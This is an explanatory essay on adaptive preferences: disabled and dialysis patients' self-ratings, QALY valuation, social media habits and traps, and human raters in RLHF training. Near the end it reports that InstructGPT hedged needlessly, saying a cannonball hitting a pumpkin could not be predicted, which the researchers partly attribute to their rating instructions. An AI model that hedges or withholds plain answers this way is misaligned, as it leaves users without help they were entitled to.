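### The disability paradox

In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger coined the term "disability paradox" for the gap between how outsiders see disabled people's lives and how disabled people rate them. According to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, they interviewed 153 people with a range of physical disabilities, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported an excellent or good quality of life. Doctors tend to expect worse, and *Surrogate Wars* cites a 2021 study in which 82.4% of physicians thought people with disabilities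 such as spinal cord injury have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people.

These two figures don't strictly contradict each other. Nearly half of the more seriously disabled people did not call their lives good, and a nondisabled group might have done so more often. The low ratings also suggest that disabled people don't call their lives good regardless of what happens to them. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, people who gave low ratings often mentioned pain and fatigue, while those who gave high ratings tended to focus on what they could still do and had found new ways of coping.

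It is less clear what a high rating means. Albrecht and Devlieger thought that people balance the good and bad in their lives, but *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the paralysing disease ALS, disputes this. It found that the patients answered by naming the good things they still experienced, without comparing their present lives with their lives before the illness. If so, a high rating is evidence that a life has plenty of good in it, but little evidence of how it compares with the life the person would have had without the illness.

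"Adaptation" also covers several different changes, as Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) found in *Whom should we ask?*, a review of 82 articles on whose ratings of health are more accurate. A paralysed cyclist may take up wheelchair sport, or become more skilful with the abilities he has left. He may also change his goals, or train himself to want only what he can achieve. New skills improve his life by almost anyone's standard. Only the last change looks much like the fox and the grapes, but it is closer to what Elster called character planning.

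### Moods on dialysis

A patient who says life is good may be hiding unhappiness from the people who look after her, or may remember her good days better than her bad ones. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to avoid both problems by asking people how they felt at that moment. They studied 49 patients with kidney failure on hemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, usually for about three hours, three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education.

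For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at a random moment in every 90-minute or two-hour period of the day and asked about their mood, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). People answered about 40 times on average. The researchers also asked them to recall their moods during the week and to predict their moods in other circumstances.

| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
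|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining life without kidney disease | 1.16 | (not asked) |

The patients' measured moods were slightly lower than the healthy people's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23, so there could be a small effect but probably not a large one. The healthy people expected to feel bad on average if they were on dialysis, whereas the patients felt fairly good, so the predictions were wrong by more than a point. The patients also remembered their week accurately, so there was no sign that they were exaggerating.

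Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and the most miserable may have refused. But most of the refusers whom the researchers asked to fill in a short questionnaire did so, and their average mood was about the same as the participants', at 0.74.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Patients thought they would have been much happier without kidney disease, and happier than the healthy people actually were. Riis and colleagues concluded that the patients didn't realise how well they had adapted. But perhaps the patients had lowered their standards, so that an ordinary healthy afternoon would count as "very pleasant" to them and only "slightly pleasant" to a healthy person. In that case their 0.70 would represent a worse mood than the same score from a healthy person.

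Riis and colleagues could not rule out that patients use the rating scale differently, but they doubted it, because in their other research patients and healthy people disagreed even more when the scale had clearly defined points. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* also concludes that changed use of scales cannot be the main explanation for disabled people's high ratings. Changed standards may still explain part of the gap between patients' reports and outsiders' predictions, but they would have to be remarkably low to explain all of it.

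Other disabilities may be harder to adapt to. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites earlier studies in which well-being declined after people became disabled, for some of them over the long term. Mood is also only part of well-being on most accounts. A hedonist could conclude from the dialysis study that the outsiders were mostly wrong. An objective-list theorist might agree that the patients feel well but still think that nine hours of dialysis a week deprives them of goods such as a career or the chance to travel.

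### Putting a number on a health state

Health services need to compare treatments that lengthen life with ones that improve it. Many use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, in which a year of full health counts as 1 and a year of worse health counts as less. This requires a number for each state of health, and one way to get it is the time trade-off question.

Menzel (2020), in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, illustrates the method with paraplegia. A researcher might ask a woman to choose between ten years with paraplegia and a shorter life in full health, and vary the length of the healthy life until she finds the two equally good. If she settles on nine healthy years, she values life with paraplegia at 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. Suppose members of the public who imagine being paralysed settle on six years (an invented number), which gives a value of 0.6.

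| Benefit of treatment, in QALYs | Patients' value (0.9) | Public's value (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the life of someone with paraplegia for 10 years | 9 | 6 |
| Restoring the use of her legs for 10 years | 1 | 4 |

A health service that used the value patients give their own lives would do more to keep paralysed people alive and less to cure them. If patients rated their lives as good as anyone's, with a value of 1, the service would count a cure as no benefit.

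Menzel thinks most patients would reject this result. They believe that their lives are worth as much to them as other people's are to those people, but also that a cure would be worth having. On his view, it isn't clear which belief they express when they answer a time trade-off question. Some patients refuse to give up any time, which may show how much they want to live rather than how little they mind being ill.

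The disagreement between patients and the public matters to individuals too. A person with a serious bowel disease may have to decide whether to undergo surgery that would leave her with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Riis and colleagues point out that if she overestimates how miserable she would be afterwards, she may be too reluctant to have the surgery.

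### Former patients as judges

Some colostomies are temporary, so some people have lived with one and then had it reversed. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, including 100 whose colostomy had been reversed. They also surveyed 567 members of the public over the internet. They asked current patients, former patients and the public time trade-off questions about life with a colostomy.

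Former colostomy patients gave life with a colostomy a much lower value than current patients did, and about the same value as people who had never had one. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* reports a gap of 0.20 between former and current colorectal cancer patients, which would add up to two quality-adjusted life years over ten years.

If Mill's test requires only experience of both states, it can't settle the disagreement between former and current patients. Most current patients meet that requirement too, because they lived without a colostomy before they had one. The former patients have had normal bowel function more recently, while the current patients know more about what a colostomy is like now.

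The former patients may know something that the current patients have forgotten. A woman who has carried a bag for five years may stop noticing how much planning it takes to leave the house, then notice it again when she no longer has to plan. If so, her later answer is the better evidence.

Smith and colleagues thought it more likely that the former patients had reconstructed the past from a general belief that colostomies are awful, since their answers were similar to those of people with no experience of one. Studies that record how patients feel before asking them to remember it lend some support to this. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women remembered their earlier condition as worse than they had reported at the time on seven of ten scales. On the 100-point scale for body image, their average rating was 83 at the time and 67 from memory. *A comparison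 of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* found that gall bladder patients overestimated how much their symptoms had improved after surgery. Menzel suggests that people who have gone through a lot to be cured may also be reluctant to admit that the cure achieved little.

But the breast cancer patients' average rating of their overall quality of life was 53 at the time and 56 when they recalled it later, a difference small enough to be chance. If people remember their overall quality of life better than particular aspects of it, faulty memory may explain less of the colostomy result than Smith and colleagues supposed.

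Standards may also have changed, in either direction. Like Elster's labourer, people may prefer whatever they are used to at the time, in which case neither group's answer is good evidence of which state is better. But the dialysis patients had not come to prefer their condition, since they thought they would be happier without it.

The two groups may have differed from the start. Patients who hated their colostomies may have been more eager to have them reversed, and those who always knew theirs were temporary had less reason to adapt. A better study would record the same patients' moods before and after the reversal, then ask them to recall their earlier moods.

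Until somebody does that, the former patients' answers are weak evidence that current patients are wrong about how their days feel. They are better evidence that former patients are glad to be rid of their colostomies. A woman may be about as cheerful as her neighbours and still be willing to give up some of her remaining life to have her colostomy reversed.

The philosopher Nir Eyal would put more trust in former patients. In *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* (2020), he proposes using their answers to correct those of current patients. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that current patients value a condition at 0.9 and former patients value it at 0.6. Eyal would then reduce current patients' ratings of similar conditions by a third, including some conditions that nobody can cure. Menzel objects that the correction assumes the former patients are right. He also sees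 no reason to lower the ratings of patients with incurable conditions to match those of former patients who don't exist, since nobody living with such a condition will ever have that point of view.

### Whose answers health agencies use

According to *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes*, most national guidelines require valuations from the public. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments are good value for the health service in England, uses patients' descriptions of their own health from a short questionnaire called the EQ-5D. Analysts then convert each description into a number with a "value set", a mathematical model based on how members of the public judged such descriptions.

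In April 2026, NICE opened a consultation on replacing its quality-of-life value set, which relied on data from the early 1990s (NICE, 2026). Researchers had developed the new set by asking 1,200 members of the public, according to Cytel's *The What, When, and Why of the Changes to NICE Methods*, so the values still come from the public rather than from patients. NICE had made the change by late August, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* by the ABPI, the trade association for British drug companies. The association expects treatments that lengthen life to look better value under the new numbers, and treatments that only improve its quality to look worse.

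By contrast, Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers valuations from people who have the condition, at least in the guidelines that Helgesson and colleagues cited in 2020.

The usual reason for asking the public is democratic legitimacy, since taxpayers pay for the treatments. That is a reason to give them a say in how a health service spends its money, but it doesn't make them better judges of life with paraplegia. Using patients' answers also has a drawback. *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?* warns that if patients have adapted well, their ratings leave less room for improvement and so weaken the case for treating them.

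Agencies could also tell the public how satisfied patients are before asking for its views. *Sick but satisfied* found that when a description of poor health included high satisfaction with life or health, people became more willing to choose a longer life in that state over a shorter one in full health. Providing this information would correct the kind of mistake the healthy people made about dialysis. But if the patients' satisfaction came from lowered hopes, the public's answers would reflect those lowered hopes too.

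### Barnes's objection

The American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that outsiders are not entitled to call disabled people's preferences adaptive and then set them aside. She made the argument in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and developed it in her book *The Minority Body* (2016), which is about physical disability. It runs roughly like this:

1. Many disabled people say that they are glad to be as they are, and some would refuse a cure.
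2. A sceptic replies that these preferences are adaptive, so they are not evidence that disability is compatible with a life as good as anyone else's.
3. But people form most of their preferences in response to their circumstances, and we don't usually discount a preference for that reason alone.
4. So the sceptic must also be assuming that these people have adapted to something bad.
5. Whether disability is bad was the question that their testimony was supposed to help answer.

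Barnes thinks disability is a "mere difference", comparable in this respect to being gay. A disabled person may miss some good things and face a lot of prejudice, but on this view disability doesn't by itself make her worse off overall. Barnes's objection to the sceptic doesn't depend on this view, because someone who is undecided about whether disability makes people worse off can still see that the sceptic has assumed the answer.

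Researchers do sometimes reason like Barnes's sceptic. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* found that adults with Down syndrome rated their lives higher than caregivers did on their behalf, and suggested that these adults may be content because they have little to compare their lives with. This may be true, but the caregivers had never lived with Down syndrome, so their limited experience is an equally good reason to doubt their ratings. The review applies this doubt mainly to the adults with Down syndrome, which makes sense only if we already have some reason to think that the caregivers are better judges.

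A sceptic can avoid arguing in a circle by claiming that disabled people would report good lives whether or not disability was bad for them. If people adapt to almost anything, their contentment isn't evidence either way. This is the sceptic's best reply because it doesn't assume that disability is bad, but it supports much less than sceptics usually want. If we discard the testimony, much of the remaining evidence consists of predictions by nondisabled people, who were badly wrong about dialysis. The complaints about pain and fatigue also show that people don't report good lives whatever happens to them.

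The sceptic would do better to listen to more of what disabled people say. The dialysis patients believed they would be happier with working kidneys, and someone who would trade a year of life to walk again evidently thinks paraplegia makes her life worse in some way. These judgments are good evidence about those particular conditions, and we can use them without assuming that disability is bad. They aren't evidence that deafness is bad for a man who has considered a cure and doesn't want one.

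Barnes's argument would also seem to stop us from discounting the contentment of Sen's "tamed housewife". Calling her contentment adaptive assumes that her situation is bad, which she denies. Khader's definition has the same problem, since it relies on a prior judgement about what flourishing requires. But Barnes does not deny that adaptive preferences exist. She only requires that we have some reason, apart from the adaptation itself, for thinking that the situation is bad.

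In some of the earlier cases, we have reason to think people are badly off even if they say otherwise, since beatings hurt and undernourishment shortens lives. Dialysis patients are ill too, but when researchers sampled their moods, they found that illness mostly had not made their days miserable. Sampling the moods of women in violent marriages would probably reveal a great deal of fear.

The argument gives more support to a wife's high rating of her own life when her husband is kind and she enjoys her days, even if she has never been allowed to handle money or leave the village alone. Her moods might be as good as anyone's. We can still object that her husband has no right to decide where she goes, but that objection is about how he treats her, and it would hold even if her life were going well. To show that she is worse off, we would need more evidence, such as accounts from women who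 have lived both ways and can say what they gained.

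## Social media users whose tastes depend on the product

Social media companies design their products to hold people's attention and earn more the longer people stay, whereas nobody designed the illness that dialysis patients adapt to. If using such a product makes people want more of it, their wanting it may be poor evidence that it is good for them. Economists call a preference endogenous when it comes partly from the institutions, products or past choices they want to use it to evaluate.

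The economist von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, asks how anyone can evaluate an economic system when the preferences used as the measuring rod change with it. Suppose the people of an island without television mostly like their evenings as they are, and ten years after television arrives most of them would hate to lose it. Television made the island worse by their old tastes and better by their new ones. A referendum at either time would favour whatever the islanders already had.

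### Changed tastes or acquired skills

Economists long avoided this difficulty by treating tastes as given. In his 1998 survey *Endogenous Preferences*, the economist Samuel Bowles argued that markets shape people's values and personalities as well as distributing goods. One of his examples is an experiment in which one player proposes how to split some money and another either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. When the experimenters described the game as a sale between a seller and a buyer, proposers offered less. Bowles also cited studies by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, which found that men who directed their own work tended to value independence elsewhere too, including in their children.

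The game is weak evidence of changed tastes, because the players may have thought that hard bargaining was more acceptable in a sale. Kohn's workers are closer to the problem, because years in a job may have changed what they cared about at home. But men who were already independent may also have looked for independent work.

In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed explaining behavior without any changes in taste. Their *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same from year to year and for everybody. On this account, a woman who listens to more music every year still has the same tastes. She wants to enjoy music, and she produces that enjoyment from recordings, time and skill. Listening builds the skill, so an hour of Bach gives her more enjoyment at fifty than at twenty, and she spends more hours on it. Past use has the opposite effect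 in a harmful addiction. Each dose gives a heroin user less than the last, so he needs more to feel the same.

We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person's tastes or skills have changed. A woman whose taste for Bach has grown will buy the same recordings as one whose skill at listening has grown, and an economist can nearly always think of some skill that would explain a change. So Stigler and Becker's assumption that tastes stay fixed is useful for research but hard to test. Whether it is true matters a great deal for welfare. If a person's tastes stay fixed, we can compare her satisfaction at twenty and at fifty on one scale, but if they have changed, we may have no common scale.

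### A habit in numbers

In a simple model of habit, a person's satisfaction depends on her current use and on a stock of past use. Let S be that stock for a woman who has just discovered a video app. It rises by one with each week of use, up to three, and falls by one with each week away, down to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a week with the app gives her 12 − 2S units of satisfaction and a week without it gives her 10 − 3S. Past use then makes the app less enjoyable, but it reduces her satisfaction without the app even more.

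| Week | Stock of past use (S) | Satisfaction if she uses the app | Satisfaction if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Each week, she is better off using the app than skipping it that week, and the gain from using it grows from 2 units to 5. Anyone who judged by her choices would conclude that she liked it more and more. Yet she gets 36 units over the four weeks, and would have gotten 40 if she had never started. From then on, she gets 6 units a week instead of 10.

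Stopping is hard even if she plans several weeks ahead. If she gives up the app in week 5, she gets 1, 4, 7 and 10 units over the next four weeks, a total of 22, compared with 24 if she keeps using it. She comes out ahead only in the fifth week, by 32 to 30, so she would keep the app indefinitely if she planned only a month at a time.

The example depends on the social media user failing to look far enough ahead, since someone who foresaw the whole path would not have started. It also depends on the kind of habit. For a woman learning the piano, past practice makes each hour more rewarding, and the whole path may be far better than its first weeks suggest. When we add up the social media user's weeks, we also assume, as Stigler and Becker do, that her 6 as a habitual user and her 10 as a non-user are on the same scale.

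### Improvements that never go in a circle

In von Weizsäcker's model, what a person wants also depends on a record of past consumption, but he denies that we can compare levels of satisfaction under different tastes. He published a first answer in 1971 for the case of two goods. Many theorists thought it would not extend to more goods, and he writes that nobody followed it up. His 2005 paper extends it to any number of goods.

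The idea depends on a person's preferences being "adaptive" in his sense. Suppose she lives one way, A, and could live another way, B. Her preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers B to A with tastes adjusted to A, she still prefers B once her tastes have adjusted to B. The reverse need not hold, since she may prefer A while living in A and B while living in B, like Elster's labourer who always prefers the place where he currently lives.

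Suppose she moves only when the new situation is better by her tastes at that moment. If she moves from A to B, her tastes then shift in B's favour, so she has no reason to go back. By contrast, a man who tires of whatever he has prefers the country when he lives in town and the town when he lives in the country. Each move is an improvement by his tastes at the time, but after two moves he is back where he started. If we counted both moves as gains, he would be better off than before in the same place. Von Weizsäcker calls preferences like his "anti-adaptive".

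The condition is not enough by itself to prevent longer circles. Suppose there are three ways of life, and a woman's rankings change as follows:

| Where she lives | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

She satisfies the condition for every pair, but if she always moves to her first choice, she goes from A to B to C and back to A. To exclude such cases, von Weizsäcker (2013) adds further requirements in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, including that preferences vary continuously and that people always want more. He then proves that a series of improvements never leads back to its starting point. The 2005 paper instead assumes that there are no such circles. The 2005 paper's proof does not carry over directly to goods that come only in whole units.

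If a series of improvements never leads a person back to where she started, economists can make some judgments about progress even though her tastes change. B counts as better than A if she could get from A to B by steps that each left her no worse off by her tastes at the time. Von Weizsäcker shows that this produces a single consistent ranking that does not change with her tastes.

This judgement is much weaker than it sounds. By his own account, B may rank above A even though the person living in A would turn B down if offered it directly, because her tastes change along the way. A company that changed its product a little every month might lead her to B without her ever making a choice she disliked. The woman with the video app also meets his condition, since she prefers using it to not using it before she has the habit, and prefers it even more strongly afterwards. He therefore seems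 committed to calling her taking up the app an improvement. He can't object that her weekly satisfaction has fallen from 10 to 6, since on his view those numbers measure the satisfaction of different tastes.

Von Weizsäcker relies here on what he calls the Improvement Axiom, that a person would rather have a series of improvements than stay where she is, even if she knows that her tastes will change. He finds this highly plausible, and it is plausible for a rising income, one of his main examples, but less so for nicotine. Someone who refuses a first cigarette because she expects to enjoy it and then need it is sensibly rejecting the axiom.

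In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) also uses "adaptive" differently from Elster, though he considers the two senses closely related. Elster meant wants that have adjusted to what is available, whereas a person whose tastes never change automatically meets von Weizsäcker's condition. Elster thought adaptation made preferences a worse guide to welfare, while von Weizsäcker holds that preferences that change with consumption can be a guide only if they are adaptive in his sense.

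### Paid to leave Facebook

Experiments with social media let us compare how much people value it before and after their habits change. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Afterwards, the researchers asked people again how much money they would want for staying off Facebook.

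People who left Facebook spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their reported well-being rose slightly, by about 0.09 of a standard deviation according to a later summary by two of the researchers. They still used Facebook much less after the experiment ended, and they put a lower price on it than before. The researchers suggest that the usual methods may therefore overstate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

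The second price may be the right one, because people gave it after trying life without Facebook. They may have learnt something from the experience, like the hens that chose the run after a few minutes inside it. For example, a man who expected to lose touch with his friends may have found that they phoned him.

But the price would also fall if he had learnt nothing and merely lost the habit, as the example of the woman with the video app shows. With a full habit, she gets 24 units from another four weeks of use and 22 from four weeks away, so she would want at least 2 units to leave. After four weeks away, her habit has gone. She would then get 40 units from another four weeks away and 36 from using the app every week, so she would give up as much as 4 units to stay away. She could have known all of this in advance, and only her stock of past use has changed.

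The two prices also suit different decisions. A government that wanted to close Facebook tomorrow would have to count the loss to habitual users, which the first price includes. Someone asking whether it was good for people to start using Facebook should leave out the loss they would feel on quitting. If tastes have changed, each price reflects the tastes people had at the time, and we need some other reason to prefer either price.

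The experiment alone can't tell us which of these happened, because we would expect learning, a fading habit and a real change of taste each to lower the price. Continued low use afterwards doesn't help much, because people who return to Facebook only occasionally don't rebuild the habit. Researchers could apply Elster's reversibility test by asking some participants to use Facebook as heavily as before for several months, then checking whether their price stayed low.

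The users' gain in reported well-being is some reason to trust the later price. But they also knew less about the news, so the gain doesn't settle the matter for anyone who thinks being well informed is part of a good life.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Another approach is to ask people who still have the habit how much they want to use a product later. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this in *Digital Addiction* (2022), using a field experiment that separated habit from lack of self-control. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements, all of whom installed an app that measured time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026, *Digital addiction*, policy brief).

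To measure habit, the researchers offered some people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If habit played no role, we would expect their use to return to normal once the payments stopped.

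To measure self-control, the researchers gave some people a tool for setting daily time limits, which took effect the following day. 89% set limits without being paid to, and their use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which people who always stuck to their plans would have no reason to do.

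From these results and a model of habit, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes a day less, if they had no self-control problems. These problems accounted for less than ten minutes of daily use for 22% of participants and more than a hundred minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants had said at the start that they did not want to change how much they used their phones.

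The estimate assumes that the plan a person makes in advance deserves more weight than what she does at the time. The people with limits had lived under them for weeks and still wanted them, so they had experienced both their plans and their temptations. This counts against the objection that a woman who breaks her limit at eleven at night knows better how badly she needs to unwind than she did at breakfast. The payments were only about 20 cents a day, so they are modest evidence. The researchers also guided people through setting the limits, and they think that merely offering the tool would have had less effect.

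The brief uses the same idea to separate addictive features from enjoyable ones. Both keep people on the app longer. A feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it when it is there. By this test, an endless video feed could be addictive for one person and enjoyable for another.

People who use a product too much may still be better off with it than without it. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers estimate that poor self-control costs American social media users a total of about $20 billion a year. They cite estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. But if those estimates rest on the prices habitual users name, they may be too high for the reasons suggested by the Facebook experiment.

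### A product people wish nobody had

Those prices can mislead even if nobody's tastes have changed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied TikTok and Instagram with American college students, more than 1,000 of them according to Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth (2026). They asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up their own accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. In Marketplace's *New research quantifies why you want to quit social media but can't* (2023), Bursztyn explains that they also asked whether students would rather keep things as they were or have the researchers deactivate their classmates' accounts along with their own, and how much they would pay for that.

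The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026) gives the averages for TikTok:

| Situation | Average value of four weeks of TikTok |
|---|---|
| The student's current network stays on it | $55 |
| Her network on it is smaller | $39 |
| The whole campus would leave (users' answers) | −$24 |
| The whole campus would leave (non-users included) | −$43 |

Users wanted to be paid $55 to leave on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. Students who used a product they wished nobody had most often gave fear of missing out as the reason. Handel and colleagues call this a product market trap. Opinions differed a good deal, and the trap was weaker for Instagram. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* reports that the platforms left 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users worse off, and that Instagram users would have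 paid only $6 on average to be rid of it.

A student can be in this trap without having formed a habit. Suppose her first choice is a campus where nobody uses TikTok, her second is to use it along with everybody else, and her last is to be the only one not using it. She could have these preferences before TikTok exists and never change them. When her friends join, she loses her first choice and takes the second. Her $55 measures how much worse being left out would be than using TikTok with everybody else, just as Vasanti's decision to stay with her husband showed only that she preferred the marriage to destitution. A time limit on her own phone would not help her, because her friends would still be on TikTok.

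The two problems can reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's habit makes staying away less attractive to her friends, they will use the product more and form their own habits.

Few if any of the students had been at a college without TikTok, so their answers about such a campus were predictions about a situation they didn't know, like those of the healthy people who imagined being on dialysis. They may have pictured long conversations at dinner, when everybody would actually have moved to another app. Their answers are good evidence that the $55 does not show TikTok to be worth having, but weaker evidence that the students would be happier if it disappeared.

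### When a system forms the wants it satisfies

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies the economists' problem to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do a large share of valuable intellectual work. Such systems could recommend and persuade while they learned what people respond to. Ruan argues that a system might become very good at satisfying wants it had helped create, so its users' satisfaction could not by itself show that the system was good for them.

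Users' satisfaction may still be some evidence if the system only slightly influences what they want. Ruan proposes that the more a system shapes what people want, the stronger the case for requiring that they endorse those wants on reflection, know how the system affects them and can reverse the effects. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how much influence any system has.

Critics could reply that a persuasive system might shape people's reflections as well as their wants. A woman whose husband has spent ten years telling her she hated Rome may think it over and still agree with him. Ruan therefore also asks for measures of well-being that don't depend on how much people use or buy, and denies that engagement is enough to measure welfare. In the experiment with bonuses and time limits, the gains in well-being came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, which the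 researchers could not have found by counting minutes on the apps.

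## People who rate chatbot answers for training

Social media companies learn what people want largely by watching what they do. Companies that build chatbots also ask people directly, by paying them to compare chatbot answers, and then train the chatbot to give the kind of answer those people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A few dozen raters can shape a product that millions use, so it matters whether their preferences are good evidence of which answers are better.

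### How comparisons become a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them.
2. The model produced between four and nine answers to each of many prompts.
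3. A contractor ranked the answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons between pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
4. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer in a pair the contractor had preferred.
5. The chatbot answered a further set of prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and the researchers' training program adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored higher.

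No person ranked the answers in the last step, so the chatbot's training depended on how well the reward model had captured the contractors' preferences. Reward models usually rely on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for answer A to a particular prompt. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have the same score, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. If A scores one point more than B, A's chance is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%.

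Researchers adjust the reward model to minimize the average penalty across all comparisons, where the penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below.

Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probability that raters would prefer one answer to another. A high score therefore means that raters would probably prefer that answer to the others on offer, which they might do even if all the answers were bad.

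### Who the raters were

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing them partly for how well they spotted sensitive content. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, three-quarters were under 35, most came from the United States or Southeast Asia, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Two contractors who ranked the same answers agreed about 73% of the time, but to save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison.

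Ouyang and colleagues also hired contractors who had produced none of the training data, to test whether the results reflected only the original raters' tastes. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. This is good evidence that InstructGPT hadn't merely learned the quirks of 40 people. But the new contractors came from the same two companies, so they may have had the same gaps in their experience.

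The raters' preferences also partly reflected those of their employer, OpenAI, which wrote their instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI told them, for example, to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When somebody asked InstructGPT what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that their own instructions were partly to blame for such hedging. They also wrote that they were not claiming that they, their contractors or their customers were the right source of preferences.

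Developers now combine human ratings with other kinds of training. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Another part rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example on a maths problem. Developers may also use AI feedback, in which a language model judges answers in place of a person. The judging model follows written principles in a version called Constitutional AI, and in another version it follows a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. A specialist such as a doctor can write the rubric and so influence the training without reading every answer.

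Lambert notes that companies often keep their best research on these methods private, so outsiders can't tell how much weight each source of feedback gets. Human preferences still affect training when an AI judge replaces the raters, because people choose the principles and the judging model may have learned its standards from earlier human ratings.

### One hundred raters

In an invented example, a developer asks 100 raters to choose between two styles of answer. Style A is a cheerful page of headings and bullet points, and style B is a short, plain explanation. Of the raters, 80 have only used chatbots that answer in style A, and they choose A 75% of the time. The other 20 have used both styles for months, and they choose B 90% of the time.

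A wins 60 comparisons in the first group and 2 in the second, or 62 out of 100. The reward gap that best fits these choices is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(62/38), or about 0.49.

| Raters | Number | Share choosing A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know only A | 80 | 75% | 1.10 in favour of A |
| Know both | 20 | 10% | 2.20 in favour of B |
| Everyone | 100 | 62% | 0.49 in favour of A |

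The experienced raters have the stronger preference, but there are too few of them to change the result. B would win only if they made up more than about 38% of the pool.

Training the chatbot on these scores can then make it use the style preferred by a modest majority almost every time. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot moves far from the model it started as. In theory, if the chatbot starts out equally likely to use either style, its final odds of using style A are e^(0.49/β) to 1, where β is the weight on the penalty. With a weight of 1, it would use style A 62% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose it. With a weight of 0.1, it would use style A more than 99% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used a weight of only 0.02, although real training may stop well short of the theoretical result.

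The formula contains only a prompt, two answers and a choice, so a choice by someone who has just encountered style B counts exactly as much as a choice by someone who has used it for months. A developer could record each rater's experience and give some raters more weight. Ouyang and colleagues make the related suggestion of training models that can take on the preferences of different groups, but somebody would still have to decide which group's preferences a given user should get.

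The 20 experienced raters could be wrong too. They may have switched to B because they were bored with A, and they might switch back in another few months. Still, the first group might well prefer the style they are used to whether or not it is better, so their votes are weak evidence, yet they make up most of the evidence used to train the reward model.

### Ignorance and adaptation among raters

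A rater may know too little about a subject to judge an answer. Someone who has never studied contract law may prefer a confident, well-organised answer that would lose the case. Her preference comes from ignorance and isn't adaptive, because she could have studied law and hasn't lowered her hopes as a result of not doing so. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise, but this helps only when contractors realise they lack it.

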